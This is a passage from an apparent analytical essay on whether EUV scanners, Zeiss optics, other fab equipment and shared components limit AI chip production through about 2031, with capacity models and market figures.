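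**0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41**

If AI developers wanted chip production to double, and each company in the supply chain prepared for 80 percent of the increase its customer wanted, Zeiss would prepare to make only 41 percent more mirrors. If each company prepared for half the increase, Zeiss would prepare to make 6 percent more.

Companies close to the demand have misjudged it too. By Patel's account, Google agreed in 2025 to sell Anthropic about a million of its AI chips, called TPUs, before Google's leaders saw how many they would need themselves. When Google asked TSMC for more, TSMC could offer perhaps 5 to 10 percent extra for 2026. Van Gerven reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has encouraged TSMC to double its leading-edge capacity over the next decade, which is only about 7 percent growth a year.

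Elon Musk made a similar complaint when he announced the Terafab plant. He said that Samsung, TSMC, Micron and others have a maximum rate at which they are "comfortable expanding", which is much lower than he would like. But Musk buys chips, and buyers benefit from spare capacity because it lowers prices, while chipmakers pay for the idle fabs. Terafab would also still depend on how fast ASML expands, since it needs ASML's scanners like any other leading-edge fab.

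Toolmakers have good reasons for this caution. In 2022 ASML set out to be able to build 90 low-NA machines a year, but in 2025 it sold about 43. Epoch AI argues that investors in AI computing are also more likely to expand in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and check the returns after each one, because growing a thousandfold at once would be ruinous if the returns disappointed. Toolmakers wait even longer for evidence of those returns, because a new scanner's chips earn money only after a fab has installed the scanner, made the chips and sent them to a data center.

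Some caution is doubt about whether the customer can pay, and it can disappear quickly. Patel says that for about four months, suppliers of computing power refused to sign deals with OpenAI because it didn't have the money, but were willing once it had raised enough.

### What ASML did when demand rose

ASML's response to rising orders offers one way to separate the two explanations. If caution were the only obstacle, ASML would raise even its near-term plans soon after demand rose, and it did so between April and July 2026.

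By October, customers wanted more machines than ASML could supply in 2027 and had finished negotiating higher prices. That gave ASML a strong commercial reason to raise its 2027 figure, but it now focused mainly on 2028 and later. This suggests that ASML couldn't easily grow by more than about 30 percent in 2027. The evidence isn't conclusive, because companies also like to announce targets that they are sure to meet.

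According to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), ASML had free cash flow of €1.3 billion in the second quarter and spent about €1.1 billion buying back its own shares, so it wasn't short of money. Either ASML saw no way to turn that money into scanners quickly, or it didn't want to risk a larger expansion.

On the same call, Dassen said that ASML would stop selling the 3600D because that model uses its own optics from Zeiss, which would run out by about the end of 2026. This small physical limit means ASML can't get extra machines in 2027 by building the older model alongside the new ones, even though customers would probably buy them.

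Both explanations are right, but for different periods. Caution explains why Zeiss didn't start building more factories in 2023 or 2024. The lack of those factories now physically limits output, and deciding in 2026 to build more would add little before 2030.

### What could expand, and when

**Within months**, ASML can assemble scanners faster, free more bays and cut back on testing. It can also sell more upgrades for scanners it has already delivered. In ASML's October results interview, published in *ASML Holding NV* (2026), Dassen said the company was "very aggressively" developing more of them. A 5 percent speed increase across all 370 low-NA scanners delivered by the end of 2026 would add as much capacity as 18 new machines, almost as many as the 20 extra that ASML plans to build in 2027.

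ASML is speeding up other machines too. Its main immersion scanners will expose 330 wafers per hour from 2027. Its new YieldStar 550, which measures how well the layers of a chip line up, is 60 percent more productive than the previous model. Fouquet said that without this improvement, measurement could have become a capacity problem, as scanners are.

Suppliers can add shifts only if their equipment is idle for part of the day. Zeiss's coating chambers and ion beams are so expensive that it probably runs them around the clock already. Extra shifts would therefore speed up assembly more than mirror production.

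**Over one to three years**, suppliers can install new machinery and train people to use it, but training can slow growth considerably. Suppose an experienced mirror maker can teach one newcomer at a time over two years. The skilled workforce can then double every two years at most, which is 41 percent a year. If teaching takes a quarter of the expert's time, output falls at first and recovers only when the newcomers can work alone. A company preparing for a boom it expects in 2029 therefore has to accept lower output in 2027.

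**After three years or more**, new factories can start production, including ASML's new campus and any mirror factory that Zeiss begins now. Second suppliers for the hardest parts could also start production in this period. Patel notes that ASML had EUV working in the early 2010s but needed another five to seven years to get it into mass production. A new maker of EUV mirrors could face a similar wait.

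### A model with a delay at each tier

A small model shows how these delays work together. A scanner needs one set of optics, one laser, one set of stages and other modules, and a place in ASML's factory. Output is therefore whatever the slowest tier can support:

**Scanners per year = the smallest of the tiers' capacities**

The starting point is ASML's plan for 85 low-NA machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. After that, the model assumes growth of 15 percent a year. Now suppose that at the end of 2026 every tier doubles its investment in new capacity. Each tier follows the original plan until its delay is over, and then grows faster:

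**Capacity in year t = planned capacity in year d × (1 + g)^(t − d)**

Here d is the delay in years and g is the yearly growth rate after the delay. The growth rate for optics is based on the assumption that doubling investment doubles the rate, from 15 to 30 percent. The other tiers grow faster because they can add people and floor space more easily. The three-year delay for optics comes from the time Zeiss has needed for its latest factory. The other delays and all the growth rates are guesses.

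| Tier | Delay | Growth after delay | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasers | 1 year | 50% | 85 | 128 | 191 | 287 | 430 |
| Stages, frames and other modules | 1 year | 40% | 85 | 119 | 167 | 233 | 327 |
| Assembly at ASML | 2 years | 40% | 85 | 110 | 154 | 216 | 302 |
| Optics | 3 years | 30% | 85 | 110 | 127 | 164 | 214 |
| **Scanners built** | | | **85** | **110** | **127** | **164** | **214** |
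| Scanners without the extra investment | | | 85 | 110 | 127 | 145 | 167 |

Doubling investment at every tier adds no output for three years, then raises it by 13 percent in 2030 and 28 percent in 2031. Over the five years, ASML builds about 65 extra scanners, an increase of 10 percent. The real result for 2027 and 2028 would probably be slightly better, because the model leaves out overtime and other quick improvements. An unexpected shortage of some small part could make it worse.

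The result depends mostly on optics. If Zeiss could cut its delay from three years to two, the gain would double to about 130 scanners. If the delay stayed at three years but optics production then grew by 60 percent a year, the gain would be about 190. In that case, ASML's own assembly would become the limit in 2031, at 302 machines.

The model also helps explain why suppliers are cautious. In 2031, there would be 430 lasers for 214 sets of optics, so TRUMPF would have doubled its investment but could sell only half of its lasers. It has good reason to wait for Zeiss to expand, even if it fully believes the forecasts for AI. Every other supplier is in the same position, so someone has to coordinate the expansion. ASML is the obvious choice because it buys from all of them.

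### What higher prices and guarantees could do

By Patel's figures, a $50 billion gigawatt data center requires $1.2 billion of scanners. Each scanner costs about $340 million and supports about $14 billion of data center construction every year. If a gigawatt requires fewer scanners, as lower estimates suggest, each scanner supports even more construction.

ASML has so far taken only a small part of this value. Patel says its early EUV machines cost about $150 million and that the price will reach about $400 million by 2028. He says ASML has never raised prices by more than it improved the machines, while Nvidia and the memory makers have taken much higher margins. ASML has now agreed on price increases with its main customers, but they will take full effect only from 2028.

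A higher price affects who gets the scanners before it affects how many are built. Chipmakers that serve AI can outbid those that mainly serve phones and PCs. Building more scanners requires investment in capacity, which would be most useful at Zeiss.

That would cost relatively little. At the end of 2025, ASML had lent or prepaid Zeiss €3.1 billion, or about $3.5 billion at the exchange rate Xinhua used in October 2026. A 16 percent surcharge on the 65 scanners planned for 2026 would have raised the same amount and added less than half a percent to the cost of a gigawatt data center.

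Guarantees might work even better than higher prices because they directly address the fear of a bust. Suppose the large technology companies promised to pay for 65 extra scanners a year for two years, whether or not anyone needed them. If none of the 130 were needed, the companies would owe about $45 billion. That is less than the cost of a one-gigawatt data center, and about 7 percent of the $600 billion that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft were expected to invest in 2026. A full guarantee would cost more because it would also have to cover the other machines in the fab.

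Technology companies already make commitments like this for electricity. Patel says a large part of Google's investment in 2026 went to deposits on gas turbines for delivery in 2028 and 2029. In chips, the commitments so far extend only partway up the supply chain. The long-term agreements between chipmakers and their customers, which ASML (2026) described in July, give TSMC or SK Hynix a reason to order scanners early, but they don't protect Zeiss if those orders later fall.

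In 2012 three of ASML's customers, Intel, Samsung and TSMC, invested in the company, which shows that fierce competitors will share the cost of a machine they all need. The first phones with EUV-made chips went on sale seven years later, but in 2012 ASML still had to make EUV work in production. Money spent now would pay for more copies of a machine that already works, which should take much less time.

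Chipmakers are still willing to cooperate. In the October interview, Fouquet said that TSMC had asked ASML to co-lead a consortium to introduce larger masks, and that all of ASML's other major customers had joined. A similar group could pay for mirror factories. But the model's three-year delay would still apply to a guarantee signed today, so it would mainly affect the supply of scanners from 2030 onward.

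### What advanced AI could change

AI could help most with work that depends on measurement and judgement. Software that better predicted the effect of each ion-beam correction could reduce how many times Zeiss has to correct and remeasure a mirror. AI could also find faults earlier during assembly, redesign parts to be easier to make, and guide new workers through tasks that now take years to learn.

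*The industrial explosion*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates how far such improvements could go across all of industry. In the first stage it describes, AI directs human workers, which it estimates could increase physical output about tenfold within a few years. This estimate multiplies three rough factors: more productive workers (2 times), better-run organisations (3 times) and more manual workers (2 times).

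These factors don't all fit toolmaking equally well. The number of workers could probably much more than double, because ASML and its main suppliers employ a tiny share of the world's workforce and AI could shorten the training. The factor of 3 for better organisation looks harder to reach, because it would mean building and testing a scanner in about seven weeks instead of 22. ASML's current effort to speed up assembly multiplies each bay's output by only 1.4.

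Some steps take time however well people organise them. Glue has to cure, glass has to cool slowly, and an ion beam has to remove material a little at a time. Fabs also have to qualify any machine that has changed. AI can analyse the test results in minutes, but a wafer still takes about three months to go through the fab.

If AI halved the time for assembly and installation but could not shorten the other steps, the time from starting a mirror to finished chips would fall from about 19 months to 14. These waiting times delay the first extra chips but don't limit growth after that. With twice as much equipment, Zeiss could make twice as many mirrors even if each one took just as long. In the long run, growth depends on how quickly AI and robots could build that equipment.

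Forethought is optimistic about how fast industry in general could grow. In the second stage of growth its essay describes, robots replace human workers, and robot factories could copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* discusses another estimate, based on tables of what each industry buys from the others. It finds that if labour were free, the economy could double roughly every year, even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. But such tables usually group many products together, so a few very specialised machines, such as Zeiss's vacuum chambers for testing mirrors, would hardly show up in them. A one-year doubling time for the whole economy is therefore weak evidence that EUV optics could double in a year.

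A commenter on *The AI industrial explosion* said that leading-edge chip production could plausibly be the main bottleneck and that doubling it every year with current technology might be tricky, but thought this was unlikely to prevent fairly fast industrial growth. The speed of growth depends largely on whether it starts from today's factories or from factories designed to multiply quickly. Zeiss designed its factories to make a few hundred nearly perfect mirrors a year, and nobody has yet tried to design a mirror factory that is easy to copy.

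Epoch AI is more sceptical. It accepts that robots could speed up construction and that AI could improve project design, but it doesn't expect lead times to fall enough to prevent a slowdown in the growth of computing power. Its best guess is that lead times rise by about a year for every tenfold increase in scale. As a counterexample, it notes that xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days, when one to two years is normal. But xAI could buy its chips and generators from companies that already made them, while ASML can buy EUV mirrors only from Zeiss.

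Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders were also doubtful in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). They gave a 46 percent chance that the world would massively scale up chip and power production by 2043, assuming the earlier steps in their argument had succeeded. Their estimate covers much more than toolmaking and predates most of the current investment boom.

Even very fast growth would take time to increase the number of working machines. If AI and robots let every tier of the supply chain double its output each year from 2029, ASML would build 220 scanners in 2029, 440 in 2030 and 880 in 2031. By the end of 2031 it would have delivered about 2,100 low-NA machines in total, compared with about 1,000 without the doubling. More than 40 percent of the 2,100 would have shipped in 2031, and at today's installation and production times, most of that year's machines would not yield finished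 chips until 2032.

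## Deposition, etching, inspection and other fab equipment

A fab can't use a scanner without the machines that prepare the wafer for it and work on the wafer afterwards. Lam Research is one of the biggest makers of those machines, and its chief financial officer, Doug Bettinger, has a rule of thumb for how much equipment AI needs. On Lam's July 2026 call, transcribed in Statementdog's *科林研發 (LRCX) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿* (2026), he said that $100 billion of data center spending leads to about $8 billion of spending on wafer fab equipment, and that the true figure is probably $1 billion or $2 billion higher. Using the higher figures, a one-gigawatt data center that costs $50 billion needs $4.5 billion to $5 billion of equipment.

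By Patel's figures, EUV scanners account for $1.2 billion of this, or about a quarter. If a gigawatt needs only 1.2 to 2 scanners, their share falls to between 8 and 15 percent. Either way, most of the money goes to other machines. The $45 billion guarantee for 130 extra scanners would grow to at least $170 billion if it also covered everything else in the fab.

### What the machines do

**Deposition** machines add films to the wafer in several ways. In chemical vapour deposition, gases react on the hot wafer and leave a solid film. In physical vapour deposition, the machine knocks atoms off a block of metal and they land on the wafer. In atomic layer deposition, the machine alternates between two gases, and each cycle adds at most one layer of atoms. This is slow, but it coats the inside of a deep, narrow hole evenly. ASM International, a Dutch company that helped found ASML, leads in atomic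 layer deposition, and Applied Materials leads in physical vapour deposition.

In **etching** machines, an electric field pulls the charged atoms of a plasma straight down, so they cut steep walls instead of spreading sideways under the resist. Lam alone has more than 40,000 chambers in fabs around the world for etching silicon and metals.

**Coating and developing** take place in a machine called a track, which is attached to the scanner and passes wafers to and from it. **Cleaning** machines wash off particles and residues between steps, usually one wafer at a time.

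**Inspection and measurement** machines check masks as well as wafers. A mask writer draws the mask's pattern with electron beams, and an inspection machine then checks it for errors, because a fault in the mask would appear on every chip.

The last group is for **packaging and testing**. To make HBM, etching machines drill deep holes through each memory die and plating machines fill them with copper. Bonders then stack and join the dies. Testers check the dies before and after stacking, since one bad die can ruin a whole stack.

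The table gives rough shares, which shift from year to year.

| Machines | Main suppliers | Share of the largest |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam, Tokyo Electron, ASM International | depends on the method |
| Etching | Lam, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials | about half |
| Coating and developing | Tokyo Electron | about 90 percent, and nearly all for EUV |
| Cleaning | Screen, Tokyo Electron, Lam | about 40 percent |
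| Inspection and measurement | KLA, Applied Materials, Hitachi High-Tech, ASML | more than half |
| Inspection of EUV masks with EUV light | Lasertec | all |
| Mask writers with many beams | IMS Nanofabrication, NuFlare | most |
| Bonders for HBM | Hanmi, ASMPT, Hanwha | varies by customer |
| Chip testers | Advantest, Teradyne | more than half |

### How fast toolmakers have expanded

Equipment sales have grown much faster than the industry expected. In July 2025, SEMI (2025), the trade association for chip equipment and materials, forecast sales of $138.1 billion for 2026. That December, it still expected annual sales to first pass $150 billion in 2027. By July 2026, SEMI (2026) had raised its 2026 forecast to $165.9 billion.

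That now looks too low as well. In December, SEMI (2026) reported that third-quarter sales were 45 percent higher than a year earlier. They rose to $48.84 billion from $40.53 billion in the second quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Global Semiconductor Equipment Billings Rise 45% to Record $48.84 Billion* (2026). Second-quarter sales were 11 percent higher than in the first quarter, which puts the first at about $36.5 billion. If fourth-quarter sales only match the third quarter's, the year's total will be near $175 billion, about a quarter more than SEMI expected in mid-2025.

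Toolmakers as a group can evidently deliver much more than planned with about a year's notice. However, some of the increase comes from higher prices, and the total includes ASML's scanners.

Lam's sales are a better test, because Lam makes no scanners. They rose 22 percent, from $6.72 billion in the June quarter to $8.22 billion in the September quarter. EconoTimes' *Lam Projects Wafer-Fabrication Equipment Spending Above $200 Billion in 2027* (2026) puts September-quarter sales 54 percent above those of a year earlier. About $2.5 billion of the June-quarter sales came from spare parts, servicing and upgrades, so sales of new machines may have grown at a different rate.

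Lam has managed this without building much. It spent $189 million on capital investment in the June quarter, less than 3 percent of its sales, and returned three times as much to shareholders. It also expanded its workforce by 9 percent that quarter, adding about 1,800 people, mostly in its factories and on the teams that install machines.

This is possible because an etching or deposition machine is a central robot with several chambers around it, each handling one wafer (or a few) independently of the others. A toolmaker can assemble chambers in parallel, in different countries, from parts that many companies know how to make. Lam has factories in three American states and in Malaysia, Taiwan, South Korea and Austria. Its chief executive, Tim Archer, said it helps that these sites and their supply chains aren't all competing for the same things. Lam is adding the most capacity in Malaysia,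 according to Futurum Group's *Lam Research Q2 FY 2026 Highlights AI-Driven Demand and Packaging Gains*.

Production is also quick. Lam turns over its inventory three times a year, so parts and unfinished machines spend about four months there on average. By comparison, Zeiss and ASML take about ten months to make a set of EUV optics and the scanner around it. Lam's newest etching machine, Akara, gives some idea of the growth this allows. The number in use has doubled every year since its launch, and Lam expects it to double again in 2027, although doubling is much easier for a new product with a small base than for a whole company.

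Lam is under some strain. In July, Archer called lead times "challenging" without giving a number of weeks, and customers were already discussing machines for fabs that will open in 2027. Bettinger said Lam was having to speed up many deliveries of parts to avoid becoming the bottleneck.

Like ASML, Lam gets more out of machines that fabs already own. Its sales of upgrades reached a record in the June quarter. It has started selling robots that do routine maintenance, and since the start of 2026 it has doubled the number of tasks they can do. A robot that puts a chamber back together correctly the first time returns it to work sooner. Archer said that removing one slow step in a fab sometimes lets the customer spend more on the next one. He said this was part of the reason Lam's estimate of industry spending for 2026 rose from $140 billion to just over $150 billion even though clean rooms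 were full.

### Whether the other machines can keep up with EUV

ASML's low-NA shipments in 2027 should add about 45 percent more wafer capacity than its 2026 shipments. Shipments of the other machines have to grow at a similar rate, or the new scanners will be short of wafers to process.

In October Lam forecast that spending on wafer fab equipment would pass $200 billion in 2027, up from the mid-$150 billions in 2026. That is a rise of roughly 30 percent, but the total includes a lot of equipment for older nodes, particularly in China, where Lam expected spending in 2026 to be flat or slightly higher. China made up 34 percent of Lam's sales in the March quarter and 26 percent in June. If the whole industry sells about 30 percent of its equipment there, and that part stays flat in 2027, spending everywhere else has to rise by about 41 percent for the total to reach $200 billion. The two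 forecasts therefore roughly agree, as expected when the same chipmakers order both kinds of machine for the same fabs.

SEMI's July forecast was lower. It had spending on wafer fab equipment reaching $200 billion only in 2028, a year later than Lam now expects. It is still useful for comparing the parts of the market:

| Equipment | 2026 | 2028 | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wafer fab equipment | $143.9 billion | $200 billion | 39% |
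| of which for logic | $78.0 billion | $104.7 billion | 34% |
| of which for DRAM | $38.8 billion | $56.9 billion | 47% |
| of which for NAND flash | $13.9 billion | $20.8 billion | 50% |
| Testing | $15.3 billion | $20.8 billion | 36% |
| Assembly and packaging | $6.7 billion | $8.6 billion | 28% |

ASML could supply 110 low-NA EUV machines in 2028, 69 percent more than in 2026. If the makers of other chipmaking equipment had expanded only enough to meet SEMI's forecast, their machines could have become the limit before EUV did. They have clearly expanded more than that, but the comparison shows that EUV won't necessarily be the first limit. Another SEMI forecast, which covers only fabs that use 300-millimetre wafers, has spending growth slowing to 3 percent in 2028 and recovering to 11 percent in 2029, so a toolmaker that believed it would be careful about hiring.

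Chipmakers can afford more machines. *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter* (Chen, 2026) reports that worldwide chip sales were $517.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That means chipmakers spent a little over 9 cents on equipment for every dollar of sales. Customers have also begun to pay Lam in advance. The amount Lam holds in payments for unfinished work rose by $213 million in the June quarter, mostly because of these deposits.

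### The near-monopolies

Four kinds of machine in the first table each come largely from one company, as EUV scanners do from ASML. Whether any of them could slow the production of AI chips depends on how hard that machine is to make and how many more are needed to make extra chips.

Tokyo Electron's tracks match EUV scanners most closely in number, because every EUV scanner in production has a track attached. If ASML ships 110 low-NA scanners in 2028, Tokyo Electron has to ship about 110 tracks to go with them, and more for the immersion scanners, whose numbers ASML may raise just as fast. But a track consists of many small units that spin, heat or cool a wafer, all far easier to make than an EUV mirror. Screen and Samsung's subsidiary Semes also make tracks, mainly for DUV. A fab would have to requalify its process before using one of theirs for EUV, so if it needed more tracks quickly,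 it would do better to help Tokyo Electron expand.

Lasertec's machine is much more like a scanner. EUV masks are mirrors, and some defects inside their reflective coating show up properly only under EUV light, so the machine needs its own EUV source and optics. A rival would need years to develop such a machine.

This monopoly is less dangerous because demand for mask inspection depends mainly on the number of masks. The roughly 20 EUV masks for a GPU die can print tens of thousands of wafers. A fab that doubles its output of the same chip doesn't need twice as many new mask designs, though it needs some extra copies because several scanners print the same layer at once, and it has to recheck masks as they collect dirt. If Lasertec fell behind, fabs could print a test wafer and look for defects that repeat at the same place in every field. This uses scanner time and other inspection machines,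 and it may find a fault later than Lasertec's machine would.

The same applies to mask writers. The most advanced ones draw with hundreds of thousands of electron beams at once, because a single beam would take far too long to draw the complicated shapes on an EUV mask. Their output limits how many new chip designs the industry can introduce more than how many chips it can make. If AI made chip design very cheap during a takeoff, companies might want many more specialised chips, each with its own set of masks. They could then run short of mask writers and inspection machines while scanners were still available.

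KLA is less able to hold up production, even though it sells more than half of all inspection and measurement equipment. It has several competitors, including ASML, whose measuring machines were selling well to all its key customers by July, according to Statementdog's transcript of ASML's call. A fab can also inspect a smaller share of its wafers for a while. It would find problems later and lose more chips to them, which would lower yield but not stop production completely.

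Testers and bonders look easier still. SEMI reports that sales of test equipment rose 55 percent in 2025 and forecasts a further 31 percent rise in 2026, which would double them in two years. It expects sales of packaging equipment to grow by less than 10 percent in 2026, but that category probably leaves out the etching and plating machines that make the copper connections through HBM dies. Lam leads in those machines, and during 2026 it raised its forecast for that year's growth in its packaging sales from more than 40 percent to more than 50 and then more than 70. Archer said that demand was hard to predict because so many customers were adopting the technology at once. Bonders are small compared with a scanner, and three or four companies make them.

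### Parts that several toolmakers share

When a fab can choose between Lam, Tokyo Electron and Applied Materials, trouble at one of them only causes a delay. A shortage of a part that all three buy from the same company is worse, because the fab can't avoid it by switching suppliers. In October, Lam said that shortages of clean-room space and some components could keep the industry from meeting demand in 2027.

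Vacuum equipment is the most obvious risk. Nearly all etching and deposition chambers work in a vacuum, as do EUV scanners. The Swiss company VAT makes around three quarters of the vacuum valves for chip equipment. Edwards, owned by Sweden's Atlas Copco, and Japan's Ebara make most of the pumps. Two American companies, MKS and Advanced Energy, supply many of the power units that create the plasma. A handful of Japanese companies, such as NGK and Kyocera, make most of the ceramic plates that hold the wafer in place.

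Suppose that valve makers could raise their output by 30 percent in a year, but toolmakers wanted 45 percent more valves. The toolmakers would get 1.30 ÷ 1.45, or about 90 percent, of the valves they ordered. If each got the same fraction of its order, each would ship about 10 percent fewer machines than planned. Ordering an etcher from a second toolmaker wouldn't help, because that toolmaker would be waiting for the same valves.

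A boom also raises demand for these parts, both to build new machines and to repair existing ones. Plasma wears away the ceramics and seals inside a chamber, and a fab that runs its machines day and night has to replace them more often. Lam had more than 100,000 chambers in fabs by early 2026, according to AllMind AI's *Lam Research Q2 2026 Lam Research Corp Earnings Call*. Spare parts for these chambers come from the same factories as parts for new machines.

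When such parts ran short in the last boom, in 2022, Lam shipped machines with pieces missing and completed them at its customers' fabs. Production was only months late. Valves, pumps and power supplies need precise machining and very clean assembly, but other companies already make versions of them, and a new plant should take perhaps one to two years. Ceramics could take longer, because a fab has to check that a new supplier's material doesn't contaminate its wafers.

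Bettinger said that Lam shares its customers' forecasts with its suppliers and with companies a couple of tiers further back. That should reduce the tendency of each company in the chain to prepare for less than its customer wants, but it doesn't eliminate it, because a valve maker can't pass on the cost of a forecast that turns out wrong.

### Newer chips need more steps per wafer

The amount of work each wafer needs is increasing, and most of the extra work is deposition and etching. The calculations so far have assumed that this amount stays the same.

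In the transistors of TSMC's 3 nm chips, including Rubin, current flows through an upright fin of silicon, with the gate (the part that switches the current) on three sides. At 2 nm, TSMC changes to **gate-all-around** transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel on all sides. To make them, the fab grows alternating thin sheets of silicon and silicon-germanium and etches them into narrow stacks. A very selective etch then removes the silicon-germanium, leaving the silicon sheets hanging between two supports. Atomic layer deposition wraps each sheet in an insulator and metal, in gaps only about 10 nm high. Most of these extra steps don't need another exposure. Archer said that the change from fins to gate-all-around roughly doubles the number of steps in which the surface needs special treatment.

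**Backside power** moves the power wires to the other side of the wafer, where they don't take up space needed for the signal wires. Once the front is finished, the fab bonds the wafer to a second one for support, turns it over and grinds away almost all of the silicon. It then etches holes down to the transistors, fills them with metal and builds the power wires on top. Intel uses this on its 18A process, and TSMC has developed a version for its A16 process. The wires on the back are wide, so making them adds much more work for bonders, grinders, etchers and deposition machines than for EUV scanners.

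DRAM is moving the same way, with memory makers adopting films and etching methods that logic makers introduced. Using more EUV layers in DRAM also requires more etching, because etching still has to transfer each exposed pattern from the resist into the material below.

NAND flash, the memory in solid-state drives, needs the most deposition and etching relative to lithography. Its cells are stacked in hundreds of layers, and the fab has to deposit every layer and then etch holes down through the whole stack. *Lithography Intensity And Long-Term Wafer Demand* (Patel and Ahmad, 2022) puts lithography at only 10 to 12 percent of the cost of equipment for NAND. AI data centers are buying large amounts of flash, and Lam's sales of equipment for NAND more than doubled between the March and June quarters. A boom in flash can therefore leave fewer etching machines for makers of AI chips, even though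 making flash doesn't require EUV scanners.

Lam's figures for NAND also allow a worked example. Archer told an analyst that the value of the equipment Lam could sell for each wafer of capacity would double between chips with somewhat over 200 layers and chips with over 500. Taller stacks take longer to process, and they need some additional machines. Take a flash fab with 1,000 chambers, and assume that the value per chamber stays the same and that the change takes six years:

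- Chambers per wafer: 2^(1/6) = 1.12, so they rise by 12 percent a year.
- Wafers: suppose they rise by 5 percent a year.
- Chambers needed after one year: 1,000 × 1.12 × 1.05 ≈ 1,180.

The fab has to buy about 180 chambers in the first year, compared with 50 for the same increase in wafers under the old design. A modest change in the work per wafer can more than triple a toolmaker's orders, because the fab has to re-equip its existing production as well as expand it.

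Going from 200 layers to 500 takes twice the equipment for the same number of wafers, but each wafer holds about 2.5 times as much memory, so the equipment per bit falls by 20 percent. In his prepared remarks, Archer measured the same doubling from 128 layers rather than 200, and on that basis the equipment per bit falls by almost half.

Logic chips should follow the same pattern on a smaller scale. A 2 nm wafer needs more etching and deposition than a 3 nm wafer, but it also provides more computing power, so a shortage of these machines could limit the number of wafers more than it limits computing power. A chipmaker facing a shortage could also keep making its AI chips at 3 nm for longer, which would give it more wafers but less efficient chips.

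## How to tell whether scanners are the limit now

An extra scanner leads to more AI chips only if a fab has room for it and there is enough memory and packaging for the chips it helps to make. Otherwise, ASML could ship twice as many scanners and AI developers would get no more computing power that year. Scanners can therefore set an upper limit on computing power that the industry has not yet reached.

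### The signs and how they can mislead

Few outsiders can see inside the fabs, but shortages affect orders, prices and stocks.

| Sign | What it suggests is short | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Orders for scanners fill ASML's schedule years ahead | Scanners | Chipmakers order early when they fear a shortage |
| Scanner prices rise quickly | Scanners | ASML may keep prices low even in a shortage |
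| Fabs run their scanners flat out and pay to speed them up | Exposures | The fab may only lack floor space for new machines |
| Chipmakers delay deliveries or buy old fabs | Clean rooms | An old fab can also come with staff and permits |
| Finished logic wafers pile up | Packaging or memory | Customers sometimes stock up because wafers are cheap |
| Memory prices rise fastest | Memory | Memory makers raise prices more readily than others |

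Prices are an especially unreliable guide to which product is scarcest, because the fastest price rise may just reflect which company is most willing to charge more. Memory makers charge as much as buyers will pay, so a shortage eventually raises their prices. ASML, by contrast, negotiates with a few long-standing customers, and Patel says that TSMC wasn't raising its prices in early 2026.

A better test came up in Patel's interview. Someone could offer ASML a billion dollars for the right to buy ten EUV scanners in two years, then sell that right to a chipmaker. The resale price would show how scarce buyers expected scanners to be. Patel doubts that ASML would agree.

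Upgrade sales are also ambiguous evidence. A faster scanner adds wafers only if exposure is the slowest step in that fab, so strong upgrade sales show that exposures are scarce. ASML's sales of services and upgrades beat its forecast by €300 million in the second quarter of 2026 and by €400 million in the third. But a fab with no free floor space would buy upgrades even if ASML had new scanners in stock.

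### What ran short, year by year

**In 2023** packaging and HBM were in short supply, while scanners were underused. *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) found that TSMC's 5 nm lines, which also made Nvidia's H100, were running below 70 percent of capacity because phone and PC sales were weak. Yet Nvidia had already sold every H100 it could make until early 2024. It ordered logic wafers well before it could package them, and TSMC stored them almost finished. Nvidia did this partly to get a better price for filling unused capacity, so the stockpile alone would be weak evidence that scanners were not the limit. But together with the unused capacity, it is strong evidence that more scanners would not have increased H100 output.

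AI chips already used most of the packaging and HBM, so Nvidia couldn't get more by outbidding phone makers. TSMC had to add packaging lines, and its packaging capacity grew from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 70,000 at the end of 2025, according to industry estimates used by Epoch AI.

**In 2024 and 2025**, power and data centers became the main worry. Patel says buyers who noticed early bought up gas turbines from Siemens, Mitsubishi and GE Vernova, and could later charge a premium for them. But Epoch AI concludes that packaging and HBM were the main limits on AI chip production in 2025. Both can be right, because packaging limits how many chips Nvidia can finish and power limits how many its customers can switch on. Epoch AI compared only the inputs to chips, so we can't tell from its result whether power was the worse problem.

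By early 2026 chips were short again. Google was filling data centers with Nvidia's GPUs because it couldn't get enough of its own TPUs made. It would have had no reason to do that if it had mainly been short of power or buildings. Old chips also normally get cheaper when better ones arrive, but AI developers were signing new contracts of two to three years for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour. The chips cost about $1.40 an hour to own and run.

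Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC's 3 nm lines to run at more than 100 percent of rated capacity in the second half of 2026, and they expected TSMC to fall short of demand for about two years. One cause was a lack of clean room space. TSMC couldn't install more machines until it had more space, and it was moving some layers to other fabs to free some up.

The other shortage was in memory. By Patel's account, the memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs. When AI developers needed more memory, prices took about a year to rise, and the makers took another three to six months to start building. He doesn't expect new fabs to make much difference until late 2027 or 2028. Meanwhile the price of ordinary DRAM roughly tripled, from $3 or $4 a gigabyte to about $12, and Micron bought an existing fab in Taiwan from a maker of older chips. Buying another company's building is a good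 sign that a chipmaker lacks clean rooms rather than machines.

The memory makers were also ordering scanners for the fabs they had begun building. Mujtaba reports in *ASML Sees Memory Chip Orders Explode Past Logic for the First Time* that memory makers ordered more from ASML than logic makers did in the first quarter of 2026. Today's memory shortage may therefore lead to a scanner shortage once those fabs are ready.

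Whether packaging is a limit is more disputed. In March, Chiam and colleagues thought the packaging shortage was easing, partly because Amkor, ASE and Intel could take some of the work. They added that TSMC had no reason to build more packaging capacity than its 3 nm wafers could fill. In June, *The Binding Constraint* (Haubert, 2026), a summary of research by the energy-data company Enverus, still called packaging the main near-term bottleneck. But it gives no figures for packaging, and the overfull 3 nm lines fit Chiam and colleagues' account better.

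### How much of each input AI already uses

If AI chips use only a small part of the supply of an input, their makers can outbid other users for more. Once AI chips use nearly all of it, their production can grow only as fast as the total supply.

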